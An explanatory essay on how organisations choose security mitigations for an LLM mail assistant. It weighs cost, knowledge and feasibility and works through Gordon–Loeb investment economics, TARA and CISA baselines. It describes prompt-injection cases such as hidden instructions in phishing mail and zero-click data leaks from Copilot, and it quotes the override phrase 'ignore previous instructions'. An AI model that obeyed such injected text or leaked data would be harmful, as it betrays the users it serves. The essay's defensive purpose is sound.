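# Cost, knowledge and technical feasibility as criteria for choosing security mitigations for AI systems

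## The decision and its three criteria

A security mitigation for an AI system is a technical or organisational measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful if it does. Mitigations range from a few lines of code that delete invisible characters to specialised hardware and staff vetting, and no organisation can afford all of them. To choose among them, an organisation has to weigh what each one costs, how well people know and understand it, and whether the organisation can build and run it.

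Take a company that gives its employees an assistant built on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The assistant reads an employee's mail and calendar, answers questions about them and sends messages in the employee's name. The security team has drawn up five candidate mitigations:

1. Strip hidden text and invisible characters from every message the assistant reads or writes.
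2. Block incoming mail that contains phrases typical of an attack, such as "ignore previous instructions".
3. Ask the employee to confirm each message before it goes out.
4. Rebuild the assistant around two models, so that the model reading outsiders' mail has no power to send anything.
5. Log what the assistant reads, writes and does, and have staff look into anything odd.

The budget covers two of these, perhaps three.

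### What can go wrong

This team is most concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text an AI model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. For example, an outsider sends the employee a message containing a hidden command. When the employee later asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant fetches the message, and the model processes the command along with everything else. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses an assistant of this type. The attacker in the paper can only send mail or calendar invitations, but can still try to make the assistant extract confidential information, send a co-worker a request to approve something dangerous, or delete a message the victim needs to see.

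Such attacks now occur outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had analysed a phishing campaign whose messages carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda's other examples included an invoice whose hidden text told the summarising model to add a fake priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign was. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking anything. All three got past Microsoft's existing defences against prompt injection, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft has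 since patched the vulnerabilities, and the researchers know of no affected customers.

Other attacks start earlier, with the data or the trained model. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives the example of a poisoned traffic-sign recognition system that mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit of 100. The system still reads unmarked signs correctly, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. One mitigation is to check a dataset's digital signature before using it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with seven foreign agencies, recommends such checks but notes that they detect only changes made after publication.

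Thieves may also want the model itself, which they can take by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Confidential computing mitigates this threat by running the model inside protected hardware, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research institute RAND and the security firm Irregular, gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts on what AI security needs most, and confidential computing came fourth in importance.

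An attacker who queries a model may also find out whether a certain person's record was in its training data, or recover parts of that data. Developers can remove identifying details before training, or use differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that these measures do not prevent extraction but limit the damage it does.

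Each of these threats has many possible mitigations. The taxonomy in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) includes infrastructure security, model training, auditing, user access, staged release and recovery from incidents. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) calls the range of mitigations for AI agents, systems that act through software tools, "effectively unbounded", so it adopted a list that other experts had already prioritised. The Australian guidance leaves priorities to each organisation's own risk assessment. A company that can afford only two of five candidate mitigations therefore gets little help in choosing between them.

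### Cost

Direct cost is what the organisation spends on the mitigation itself: purchase, engineering, computing, staff time and upkeep. Indirect cost is the loss the mitigation causes elsewhere: reduced usefulness, delay, wrongly blocked requests or slower development. Either can be one-off or recurring. Rebuilding the mail assistant around two models has a large direct cost, mostly at the start, and a one-off indirect cost because it postpones the launch. Logging costs little to switch on but a lot to maintain, because somebody has to read the alerts. Confirmation costs little to build, but it delays employees by a few seconds at a time, every working day.

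Security budgets normally record only direct costs, so confirmation looks inexpensive. Whether it is depends on details the budget leaves out, such as the burden of reviewing messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge this burden to be fairly low on a desktop computer and much higher through a voice interface. They add that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the burden can also reduce the protection that confirmation provides.

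An indirect cost of some mitigations is a less accurate model. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told organisations in a presentation that they cannot maximise both a system's accuracy and its robustness to attack, and must decide which matters more to them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reaches a similar view from a review of the literature: countermeasures always cost something and often reduce a model's accuracy, so choosing among them is partly an economic decision. The drawbacks vary by mitigation. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, using file formats that cannot carry executable code protects a downloaded model and rarely has any significant downside. Training several models on the same problem and comparing their outputs takes far more resources, which may make it impractical where the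 risk is low.

### Knowledge

The knowledge criterion covers how widely known a mitigation is, how well people understand how it works, and how well they understand its limits. A mitigation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Awareness means having heard of the mitigation or the attack it addresses. Among practitioners, it has often been low. In an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues, which Appel cites, almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common types of attack the interviewers named. The study predates the current generation of AI products, and awareness has probably risen since, at least of prompt injection.

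A mitigation is understood if someone can explain why it works and where it stops working. The phrase filter on the company's list shows why understanding needs separate treatment. Everybody in the field knows of such filters, and specialists also understand them well, but they mostly understand how to get round them. A high score for knowledge therefore doesn't always count in a mitigation's favour, since it may only mean that the mitigation's faults are well known.

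The last part is the skill of the organisation's own staff. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, drew on interviews with five clients in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know that their operations used AI or what risks came with it. The others recognised the risks but had no staff who could assess and manage them. Five interviews from 2024 are weak evidence about industry as a whole, but OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of security practitioners, also describes a general lack of expertise. For the mail assistant, published research on the two-model design is of limited use to a company if none of its engineers can tell a sound implementation from a flawed one.

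### Technical feasibility

A mitigation is technically feasible if an organisation can build and run it in a given system, at the needed scale, with technology available by the needed date. People who disagree about feasibility often have different stages in mind.

A mitigation is *possible in principle* if nothing known rules it out. It is *demonstrated* once somebody has built a working version, even if only in a research setting. It is *deployable here* if this organisation can put it into this system. It is *deployable at scale* if it keeps working across all the system's users, messages and machines.

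The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes methods for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation as still in development. The two-model design is more mature, since researchers have specified it in detail and built closely related systems. But whether an organisation can deploy it depends on who controls the software. A company can restructure a mail assistant it wrote itself, but not a finished product it rents. Renting is common. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* predicts that most organisations will acquire models from others because training a large model costs so much, and that they will have little or no means of determining the risks of running them.

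Some measures that work well in a small trial become impractical at scale. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider requiring a person to approve every data transfer by an assistant that answers questions by querying databases. They conclude that this is not practical in operation, because the number of approvals would grow with the number of questions, the steps the assistant takes for each question and the database requests.

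Feasibility and cost overlap because money can buy engineers and hardware. It helps to count anything the organisation could buy as a cost, and to treat a mitigation as infeasible only if no realistic payment would deliver it in time. Gekker and colleagues list distribution, integration and organisational capacity alongside cost as barriers that delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes.

### Effectiveness is a separate quantity

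None of the three criteria measures how much safer a mitigation makes the system. That is its effectiveness: how far it lowers the probability or the harm of a successful attack. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful event in some period and *H* the loss it would cause. The expected loss is *p* × *H*. If a mitigation changes the two values to *p*′ and *H*′, the expected loss it removes is

*pH* − *p*′*H*′.

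This expression includes none of the three criteria. A mitigation can be cheap, widely known and easy to deploy but barely change *p* or *H*.

The phrase filter comes close to that. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The filter will still catch attackers who copy an old attack word for word, but it removes little of the risk from anyone who makes an effort. It may do harm if the company counts it as one of its two purchases.

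Effectiveness also depends on the attacker's goal. In the two-model design, a privileged model receives the employee's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outsiders. It delegates reading incoming messages to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored under a label. The privileged model handles only the label, and ordinary software inserts the text when the message is sent. A command hidden in an incoming message therefore can't make the assistant delete a message or start a new one, but it can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if the quarantined model drafts a reply, the attacker may get it to encode confidential data in the draft or address instructions to the victim's colleagues.

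An employee asked to confirm that draft would catch many crude manipulations of it, but not data encoded in invisible characters. Stripping those characters closes that gap at little expense. So a mitigation's value partly depends on which others the company has already chosen, and scoring each one separately will not reflect this. Barracuda also says that no single control stops every variation of these attacks.

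Figures for effectiveness are harder to find than prices. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a study of expert opinion, ends by calling for data on changes in incident rates and on implementation costs, which opinion could not supply. Until such data exist, understanding can partly replace measurement, since a team that knows why a mitigation works can at least predict which attacks will defeat it.

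### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Security teams have made choices like this for decades, and much of their experience carries over. The exceptions matter most for the mail assistant.

In ordinary software, engineers can usually keep data apart from instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database never interprets the visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent defence. David C explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that good practice has all but eliminated SQL injection. He also finds that many experienced web-security professionals assume the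 two problems are alike. People skilled in web security can therefore misjudge prompt injection, which makes staff knowledge harder to score.

Many AI mitigations, such as training a model to ignore injected commands or adding a second model to detect them, make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. An access rule in a conventional program, by contrast, either permits an action or forbids it. Part of the reason is that developers train AI systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour, and Berghoff and colleagues point out that people usually cannot tell why a trained system gives the answers it does. A test result for such a mitigation is a success rate for the attacks tested, and an attacker who can retry may keep going until one attack works. This is why David C advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.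 The first and fourth items on the company's list are safeguards of this type, though the first is more modest.

Methods also change within months. Security professionals have dealt with SQL injection for nearly 30 years, but the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and David C places one of the first major publications on preventing it through system design in 2025. The attacks on Copilot that Simonovich disclosed came a year after EchoLeak, a similar flaw in the same product. An assessment of any of the three criteria therefore needs a date, and the recurring cost of a mitigation includes checking whether it still works.

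People disagree about how much weight to give cost, knowledge and feasibility. Some rank mitigations by the risk each removes per unit of cost, and consider knowledge and feasibility only to the extent that they change that ratio. Others put established, affordable measures first because they think estimates of risk are too poor to support a finer ranking. A third group starts with the attacker the system is likely to face, requires measures sufficient to stop that attacker, and uses cost only to choose among those measures.

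## The case for ranking by risk reduced per unit of cost

Some people rank mitigations by the expected loss each removes per unit of cost, because money spent on one mitigation cannot be spent on another. Suppose the last $1,000 of a company's security budget pays for extra log review and removes $1,200 of expected loss, but would remove $3,000 if spent on a better filter for hidden text. Moving the money would lower the expected loss by a further $1,800 without changing the budget. A plan can be the best available only if no such transfer would lower the expected loss.

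On this view, knowledge and feasibility matter only because they affect the estimates of risk reduction and cost. A mitigation that nobody can build into the system reduces no risk, so it drops out of the ranking. If the company's engineers have a 60% chance of building a mitigation correctly, and a faulty version gives no protection, the company should count 60% of its benefit. Giving a mitigation separate points for being well understood or easy to build would count the same advantage twice.

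### Expected loss and return

To set the expected loss that a mitigation removes, *pH* − *p*′*H*′, against its cost *c*, Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, use a common measure called the return on security investment:

ROSI = (*pH* − *p*′*H*′ − *c*) / *c*.

A mitigation with a ROSI of zero breaks even, and one with a ROSI of 100% removes twice as much expected loss as it costs. The cost must include indirect costs, such as disrupted work, which Carfora and Orlando consider hard to assess.

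Take three of the mitigations for the mail assistant, with invented figures:

| Mitigation | Cost | Expected loss removed | Removed per dollar | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip hidden text | $10,000 | $60,000 | $6.00 | 500% |
| Confirm each message | $80,000 | $160,000 | $2.00 | 100% |
| Rebuild around two models | $150,000 | $270,000 | $1.80 | 80% |

With a budget of $160,000, a company that works down the list buys stripping and confirmation, which together remove $220,000 of expected loss. It has $70,000 left and cannot afford the rebuild. Buying stripping and the rebuild would have used the whole budget and removed $330,000 of expected loss. Ranking by ratio is reliable when each item is small compared with the budget. When a few large items compete, the company should compare whole combinations.

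The example also assumes that the effects add up, which is rarely true of mitigations against the same attack. If an attack has a 40% chance of success and two independent mitigations each halve it, the first cuts the chance to 20% and the second only to 10%. Whichever one the company buys first, the other then removes half as much risk, so the company has to recalculate the ranking after every purchase.

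### The Gordon–Loeb model

A ranking shows what to buy next but not when to stop buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the stopping point for a firm protecting one set of information against one threat. Their model has four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability: the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
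- *L*, the potential loss: the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks at all. The expected loss without further spending is therefore *vL*.
- *z*, the extra amount the firm spends.
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers *S*, but by less than the dollar before it. One family of functions with this property is

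*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*,

where *α* and *β* describe how productive the spending is. The firm then chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*.

Net benefit rises as long as another dollar of spending removes more than a dollar of expected loss. The firm should stop when the two are equal. For this family, the best amount to spend, *ẑ*, is

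*ẑ* = [(*vβαL*)^(1/(*β*+1)) − 1] / *α*.

Suppose *v* = 0.5, *L* = $1 million, *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 1. The product *vβαL* is 5, and its square root is about 2.236. Subtracting 1 and dividing by *α* gives about $123,600. The table shows the results for amounts below and above this.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss left | Net benefit | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.0% | $500,000 | $0 | – |
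| $50,000 | 33.3% | $333,300 | $116,700 | 233% |
| $100,000 | 25.0% | $250,000 | $150,000 | 150% |
| $123,600 | 22.4% | $223,600 | $152,800 | 124% |
| $200,000 | 16.7% | $166,700 | $133,300 | 67% |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $125,000 | $75,000 | 25% |

ROSI is highest for the smallest outlay and falls as spending rises, so a firm that tried to maximise it would spend almost nothing. Spending decisions should depend on the return on the next dollar rather than the average return, which is what ROSI measures. At $200,000 the ROSI is still 67%, but the firm has overspent because the last dollars each reduced expected loss by less than a dollar.

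Spending should depend on how much expected loss it removes, so a large risk does not always justify large spending. In the example, a firm with a vulnerability below 0.1 should spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar would save less than it cost. Gordon and Loeb also examined a second family, *S* = *v*^(*αz*+1), in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With *α* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7.

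*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, turns it into a procedure. The firm multiplies the value of each information set by its vulnerability to get the expected loss, then spends $1 million at a time on protecting a set as long as each million reduces the expected loss by at least $1 million. In a hypothetical example, a set worth $100 million has a 60% chance of a breach, and spending *z* million dollars divides that chance by (1 + *z*)². The first million saves $45 million, the fourth about $1.4 million and the fifth only $0.7 million, so the firm stops at four. A set of the same value with an 80% chance of a breach gets only three million, because the guide assumes that early spending on it is more productive, which leaves less to gain from a fourth million.

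The model also allows for risk that no spending can remove. This is useful for prompt injection, which David C doubts anyone will ever eliminate. Gordon and Loeb show that their limit on spending still holds for the first family when part of the vulnerability is permanent.

### The 37% bound and its exceptions

The model's best-known result is Gordon and Loeb's proof that, for both families, the best amount to spend is less than *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. That bound is about 37% of the expected loss, or $183,900 in the worked example. The true optimum is often well below it. In the first family, the optimum cannot exceed (*β*/(*β* + 1))^(*β*+1) of the expected loss, which is 25% when *β* = 1 and approaches 37% only as *β* grows without limit.

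Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound applied more widely. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever *S* never rises with spending and is log-convex in *z*, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the last.

The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the optimum. At that point one more dollar removes exactly one dollar from *R*, so the logarithm of the expected loss is falling at a rate of 1/*R* per dollar. A convex curve never goes below its tangent. Following the tangent back from *ẑ* to zero spending therefore gives

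log *vL* ≥ log *R* + *ẑ*/*R*,

and rearranging this gives

*ẑ*/*vL* ≤ (*ẑ*/*R*) *e*^(−*ẑ*/*R*).

The right-hand side has the form *y e*^(−*y*), which is never greater than 1/*e*.

Lelarge also explains why breach functions might have this shape. Suppose a firm can choose among many independent protections, each of which multiplies the probability of a breach by some factor. The firm first buys those that shrink the probability by the largest proportion per dollar, so later purchases achieve less per dollar. If the firm can also buy fractions of a protection, the breach function is log-convex. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI systems. Two detectors trained on similar examples may miss the same reworded attack, so they are not independent. A half-finished redesign of a mail assistant gives little protection, so a firm can't usefully buy a fraction of it.

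Outside these conditions the bound can fail. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending a finite amount *b*:

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for *z* < *b*, and 0 from then on.

With suitable values of *b*, the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss as *k* falls towards 2. Willemson showed that a slightly altered version of this function meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, which makes the altered version a counterexample. He considers one of those conditions, a smoothness condition, unnecessary, and dropping it allows *k* to fall below 2 and the share to get arbitrarily close to 100%. At *k* = 1.1, the share is 79%.

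If a redesign costs $450,000 and removes an expected loss of $500,000 entirely, and no cheaper version exists, it is worth buying even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb say that their result depends on spending that comes in small amounts with no new fixed costs. A company should not reject a rebuild of its mail assistant just because the price is above 37% of the expected loss. This and the other counterexamples are consistent with the underlying rule, because in each one the firm still chooses the spending with the largest net benefit.

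### TARA, a version that uses scores

Few organisations can estimate a breach function, so practitioners often use scores instead. One well-documented method is Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA), from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Wynn, Whitmore and colleagues designed it for military systems facing attackers with the skill and resources to get past outer defences (*Threat Assessment & Remediation Analysis (TARA)*, 2011). Wynn (2014) reports in *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA)* that MITRE had by then carried out more than a dozen TARA assessments for US Air Force, Navy and Army programmes.

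The assessors begin with a model of the system and search a catalogue for attack vectors, the methods an attacker could use against it. They discard the implausible ones and rank the rest by risk, using either a grid of likelihood and impact or a weighted score. If time or money is short, they set the lowest-ranked vectors aside.

The catalogue also records which countermeasures work against each vector, and whether they prevent the attack or limit its damage. The assessors give each countermeasure a utility score by adding up its effects on the remaining vectors. In Wynn's example, prevention counts for 3 points and damage limitation for 2, so a countermeasure that prevents one attack and limits the damage from another scores 5. The assessors then rate lifetime cost from very low to very high, convert the rating to a number and divide the utility score by that number.

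Before choosing from the top of the ranked list, a programme sets a minimum number of countermeasures for every attack vector, according to how much risk it will tolerate. A medium level of assurance might require three countermeasures per vector, including at least one of each type, and a high level might require five, with at least two of each. For the mail assistant, logging could stay on the list under such a rule despite its poor ratio of risk reduced to cost, because it limits damage when prevention fails.

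TARA is easier to apply than the Gordon–Loeb model, but the utility in its ratio depends on how many attack vectors a countermeasure affects, not on how much loss it prevents. A measure that slightly hinders five minor attacks can therefore outrank one that completely stops the most damaging attack. Wynn acknowledges that countermeasures against the same vector may not be equally effective and calls the scheme a gross simplification.

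The ranking can also depend on how cost ratings are converted into numbers. Wynn allows the five ratings to be scored as either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose one countermeasure has a utility of 5 and a high cost, and another has a utility of 3 and a medium cost. On the first scale their utility-to-cost ratios are 1.25 and 1.00, so the more expensive one ranks first. On the second scale the ratios are 0.63 and 0.75, so the order reverses. Assessors should try both scales and trust only the parts of the ranking that are the same on both.

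### When the probabilities are unknown

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can supply the numbers it requires. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of an attack or of its success. The data are thin even for conventional breaches. Carfora and Orlando used a public record of US data breaches that they describe as the most complete available, but it omits undisclosed incidents and gives the number of records exposed, not the financial loss.

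The estimates are even harder to make for AI systems. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues argued in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) that existing risk frameworks did not extend naturally to machine learning and that new classes of attack kept emerging. The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to how often a new kind of attack will occur.

Willemson saw no reason to assume that any function in the Gordon–Loeb model's two original families describes a real system. The security blog Active Cyber (2026) counts more than 2,100 citations of the model, with more in 2025 than in any earlier year, but citing the model doesn't test whether its functions are realistic.

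Defenders of the approach can reply that many decisions require less information than this. Mitigations against the same attack share the same starting probability and loss, so both cancel out when a company compares those mitigations. If one mitigation cuts the expected loss from prompt injection by 60% for $20,000 and another cuts it by 30% for $15,000, the first has the better ratio however common the attack is. The company needs to know the probability and loss only when it compares mitigations against different threats, such as prompt injection and model theft.

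An organization can also work backwards from a mitigation's price to the probability of loss that would justify it. A $20,000 mitigation that halves the probability of a $1 million loss pays for itself if the probability without it is above 4%. People who can't agree on an exact probability may well agree that it is above 4%.

The cost of a wrong estimate depends on which number is wrong. Suppose the firm in the worked example spends $123,600 because it believes *v* is 0.5, when the true value is 0.25. It should have spent about $58,100, and the mistake reduces its net benefit by about $19,000. Now suppose the firm is right about *v*, but its spending is only a tenth as productive as it believed, so *α* is 0.000001. It should then have spent nothing, and it loses about $68,600 overall. A tenfold error is larger than a twofold one, but errors of that size are plausible for an AI mitigation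 whose makers have tested it only against old attacks. A company with limited time for research should generally spend more of it studying how well a mitigation works than how often attacks happen.

The approach is weaker for very large losses. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and they explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. Their original calculation also leaves out losses to outsiders. Carfora and Orlando add a measure that replaces the average loss remaining after the investment with a worst-case loss, such as the level exceeded only 5% of the time. They conclude that maximising expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision.

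In the worked example, where an attack is certain to come and a breach costs $1 million, a firm that spends the optimal $123,600 still has a 22% chance of losing the full million. Cutting that chance to 5% would cost $900,000 in total, nearly twice the original expected loss. A firm that could absorb a $1 million loss should not spend this much, but a firm that the loss would bankrupt might have good reason to.

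### When attackers adapt

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, whatever the firm does. Real attackers can try again, or give up if success becomes too expensive. Ebel and Mitra, in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who observes the defences and then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker an amount *a* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a breach brings a gain *G*. A rational attacker makes no attempt at all if *s* is at or below

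1 − *e*^(−*a*/*G*).

Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this threshold the price of deterrence. They find that, over broad ranges of vulnerability, the defender should spend more than the original model recommends, sometimes nearly as much as the potential loss.

In one example, the defender stands to lose $100,000, the attacker stands to gain $70,000, and each attempt costs $3,500. Deterring the attacker requires a success rate below about 4.9% per attempt. If the initial vulnerability is 0.6, the best amount to spend under the original model is about $14,600. With the attacker included, it is about $87,900, which is enough to stop the attacks altogether. If the initial vulnerability is just above 0.65, deterrence costs more than it saves, and the best amount drops abruptly to zero.

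At a vulnerability of 0.6, the first few thousand dollars save slightly less than they cost, because the attacker makes more attempts. A firm that followed the procedure in *Investing in Cybersecurity* in small steps would therefore spend nothing and miss the better outcome at $87,900. It can avoid this by comparing complete plans and estimating what *p*′ will be after the attacker responds.

The result also suggests preferring mitigations that reduce *G* over those that reduce the attack's success rate. Once an attacker has written a malicious email, sending it again costs almost nothing. If *a* is $1 and *G* is $70,000, deterrence requires a success rate below about 1 in 70,000, which would be hard to achieve with a filter or a specially trained model. Reducing *G* may be easier. An assistant that can't send data to outsiders gives the attacker less to gain, however often an injection succeeds.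 Ebel and Mitra assume a purely commercial attacker, though, and one motivated by politics or revenge may continue at a loss.

Attacks may also come in bursts, for example after somebody publishes a new vulnerability. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single decision with continuous spending over a year. In this model, each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. Under the standard settings, the attack rate starts at 27 a year, each attack raises it by 9, and half of that increase fades in about 17 days. The firm faces roughly 60 attacks a year. Its defences also lose value at a rate of 20% a year as technology ages, so it has to keep spending to maintain the same level of protection.

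Under these conditions, the best policy is to spend more after an attack and less in quiet periods. Callegaro and colleagues report significant improvements over fixed plans and over plans that assume attacks arrive independently. Lacking reliable estimates, they chose an attack rate they considered reasonable for a single organisation, and nobody has fitted the model to attacks on AI systems. If attacks on AI systems do cluster, a mitigation that a company can strengthen at short notice is worth more than its yearly average suggests. The company with the mail assistant could assign more staff to its logs, or require confirmation for more types of message, within a day of an attack. It could not rebuild the assistant that quickly, so it would have to justify the rebuild by the losses it expects over several years.

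## The case for putting established, affordable measures first

Supporters of this view doubt that most organisations should try to calculate expected loss. A small firm has no way to estimate a breach function, and a large one may only be able to guess. Either can still check whether staff reuse passwords, whether the mail assistant's account can open files it never needs, and whether somebody installed last month's updates. Supporters think organisations should do these basic checks first, starting with what they can afford, and rank measures more precisely later.

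Part of the argument is that a national agency can judge risk better than a single company can. A company sees few attacks and may not notice all of them, while an agency learns of incidents at many organisations. The agency can therefore work out which weaknesses attackers use and publish one list for everybody. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports that organisations often ask it which practices reduce risk most.

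Supporters also expect most attackers to use weaknesses that defenders already know about. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password does not need a new technique, and an advanced mitigation achieves little while that easier route stays open.

Familiar measures are also more likely to work as intended. People who rank mitigations by risk reduced per unit of cost can prefer a familiar measure to a more powerful new one too, because they discount a mitigation's benefit if staff may implement it incorrectly. They differ from supporters of baselines when nobody knows how likely a mistake is. If staff understand a measure, supporters of baselines then take that as a sign that staff will implement it correctly and that somebody will notice if it later stops working.

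### How CISA chose and rated its goals

The best-developed list of this type is CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals Version 2.0* (2025), a set of 34 voluntary goals for operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water utilities. CISA included a practice only if it met all of these criteria:

- It has demonstrated value against threats that are common across sectors.
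- It is clear, actionable and easy to define.
- Small and medium-sized organisations can carry it out fairly easily and without prohibitive cost.

CISA's list includes, for example, making sure that no internet-facing system has a vulnerability that attackers are known to exploit. CISA left out "implement zero trust", an approach in which systems check every request for access, including those from inside the network. It considers zero trust very effective, but expects many small organisations to struggle with it before they have met the other goals. A measure must therefore be feasible to make the list, however effective it is.

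Version 2.0 rates each goal on three scales:

- **Cost** is the expense of implementing, maintaining and disposing of whatever the goal requires. Low means under 5% of the organisation's annual security budget, moderate 5% to 15%, and high over 15%.
- **Impact** depends on the harm that the goal guards against. At the low level the organisation could still carry out its mission, at the moderate level it would lose part of it, and at the high level it could not carry it out at all.
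- **Ease of implementation** covers time and expertise. A simple goal takes a few months and minimal expertise, a moderate one takes four to eight months, and a complex one takes about a year or longer and significant expertise.

These four goals all matter to the company with the mail assistant:

| Goal | Cost | Impact | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every account and process only the privileges it needs | Low | High | Simple |
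| Collect and store security logs | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Find and fix known vulnerabilities | High | High | Complex |
| Maintain a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Low | Low | Moderate |

CISA rates 30 of the 34 goals high for impact, so an organisation that sorts the list will mostly be sorting by cost and ease. Five goals combine low cost, high impact and simple implementation: changing default passwords, requiring strong ones, keeping credentials unique, giving administrators separate accounts for everyday work, and limiting privileges.

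Even this minimum list is expensive. CISA rates the cost of 14 goals as moderate and of four as high. If those ratings are taken literally, the 18 goals would use at least 130% of a year's security budget (14 × 5% plus 4 × 15%). Most organisations have already met some of the goals and can spread the others over several years, but few could meet them all at once.

A measure's cost rating also depends on the size of the organisation. A backup service costing $10,000 a year takes 20% of a $50,000 security budget but 1% of a $1 million budget, so it is high-cost for the first organisation and low-cost for the second. CISA publishes a single rating for all organisations, and each organisation should replace it with its own figure.

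In *Quantifying Cross Sector Cyber Performance Goals (CPGs)*, a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, Tucker (2023) described the first version's vaguer ratings as estimates and called for a uniform standard of measurement. He also pointed out that many methods exist for quantifying the impact of a risk, but few help measure how well a control works. Version 2.0 defines the ratings, but a high impact rating still indicates the severity of the harm, not how often the measure prevents it, so nobody can calculate *pH* − *p*′*H*′ from it.

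CISA still recommends a cost-benefit analysis for any goal an organisation is thinking of skipping, especially an expensive one. The organisation adopts measures by default and uses the analysis to justify exceptions, whereas under the Gordon–Loeb model it would have to justify every purchase this way.

### Australia's older ratings

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* rates 37 strategies for ordinary IT. It grades the effectiveness of each as "essential", "excellent", "very good", "good" or "limited", and separately rates upfront cost, ongoing maintenance and likely user resistance. User resistance is an indirect cost that CISA does not rate. For example, blocking unapproved USB sticks and phones scores high for resistance, while patching applications scores low.

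The agency's suggested order ignores cost. An organisation starts with the threats that concern it most, applies the essential strategies against them, then the excellent ones, and continues down the grades until the remaining risk is acceptable. Within each step, it protects its most exposed users and computers first. None of the eight essential strategies has a low upfront cost, and five have a high one. Five other strategies score low on upfront cost, maintenance and resistance, but two of them have only "limited" effectiveness. A company that bought only the cheapest strategies would therefore miss all the essential ones and get some of the weakest protection on the list.

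The two agencies also disagree about what some measures cost:

| Measure | CISA: cost | CISA: ease | Australia: upfront cost | Australia: maintenance | Australia: user resistance | Australia: effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting privileges | Low | Simple | High | Medium | Medium | Essential |
| Multi-factor authentication | Moderate | Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Essential |
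| Staff training | Low | Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Good |
| Backups | High | Moderate | High | High | Low | Essential |
| Blocking spoofed email | Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very good |

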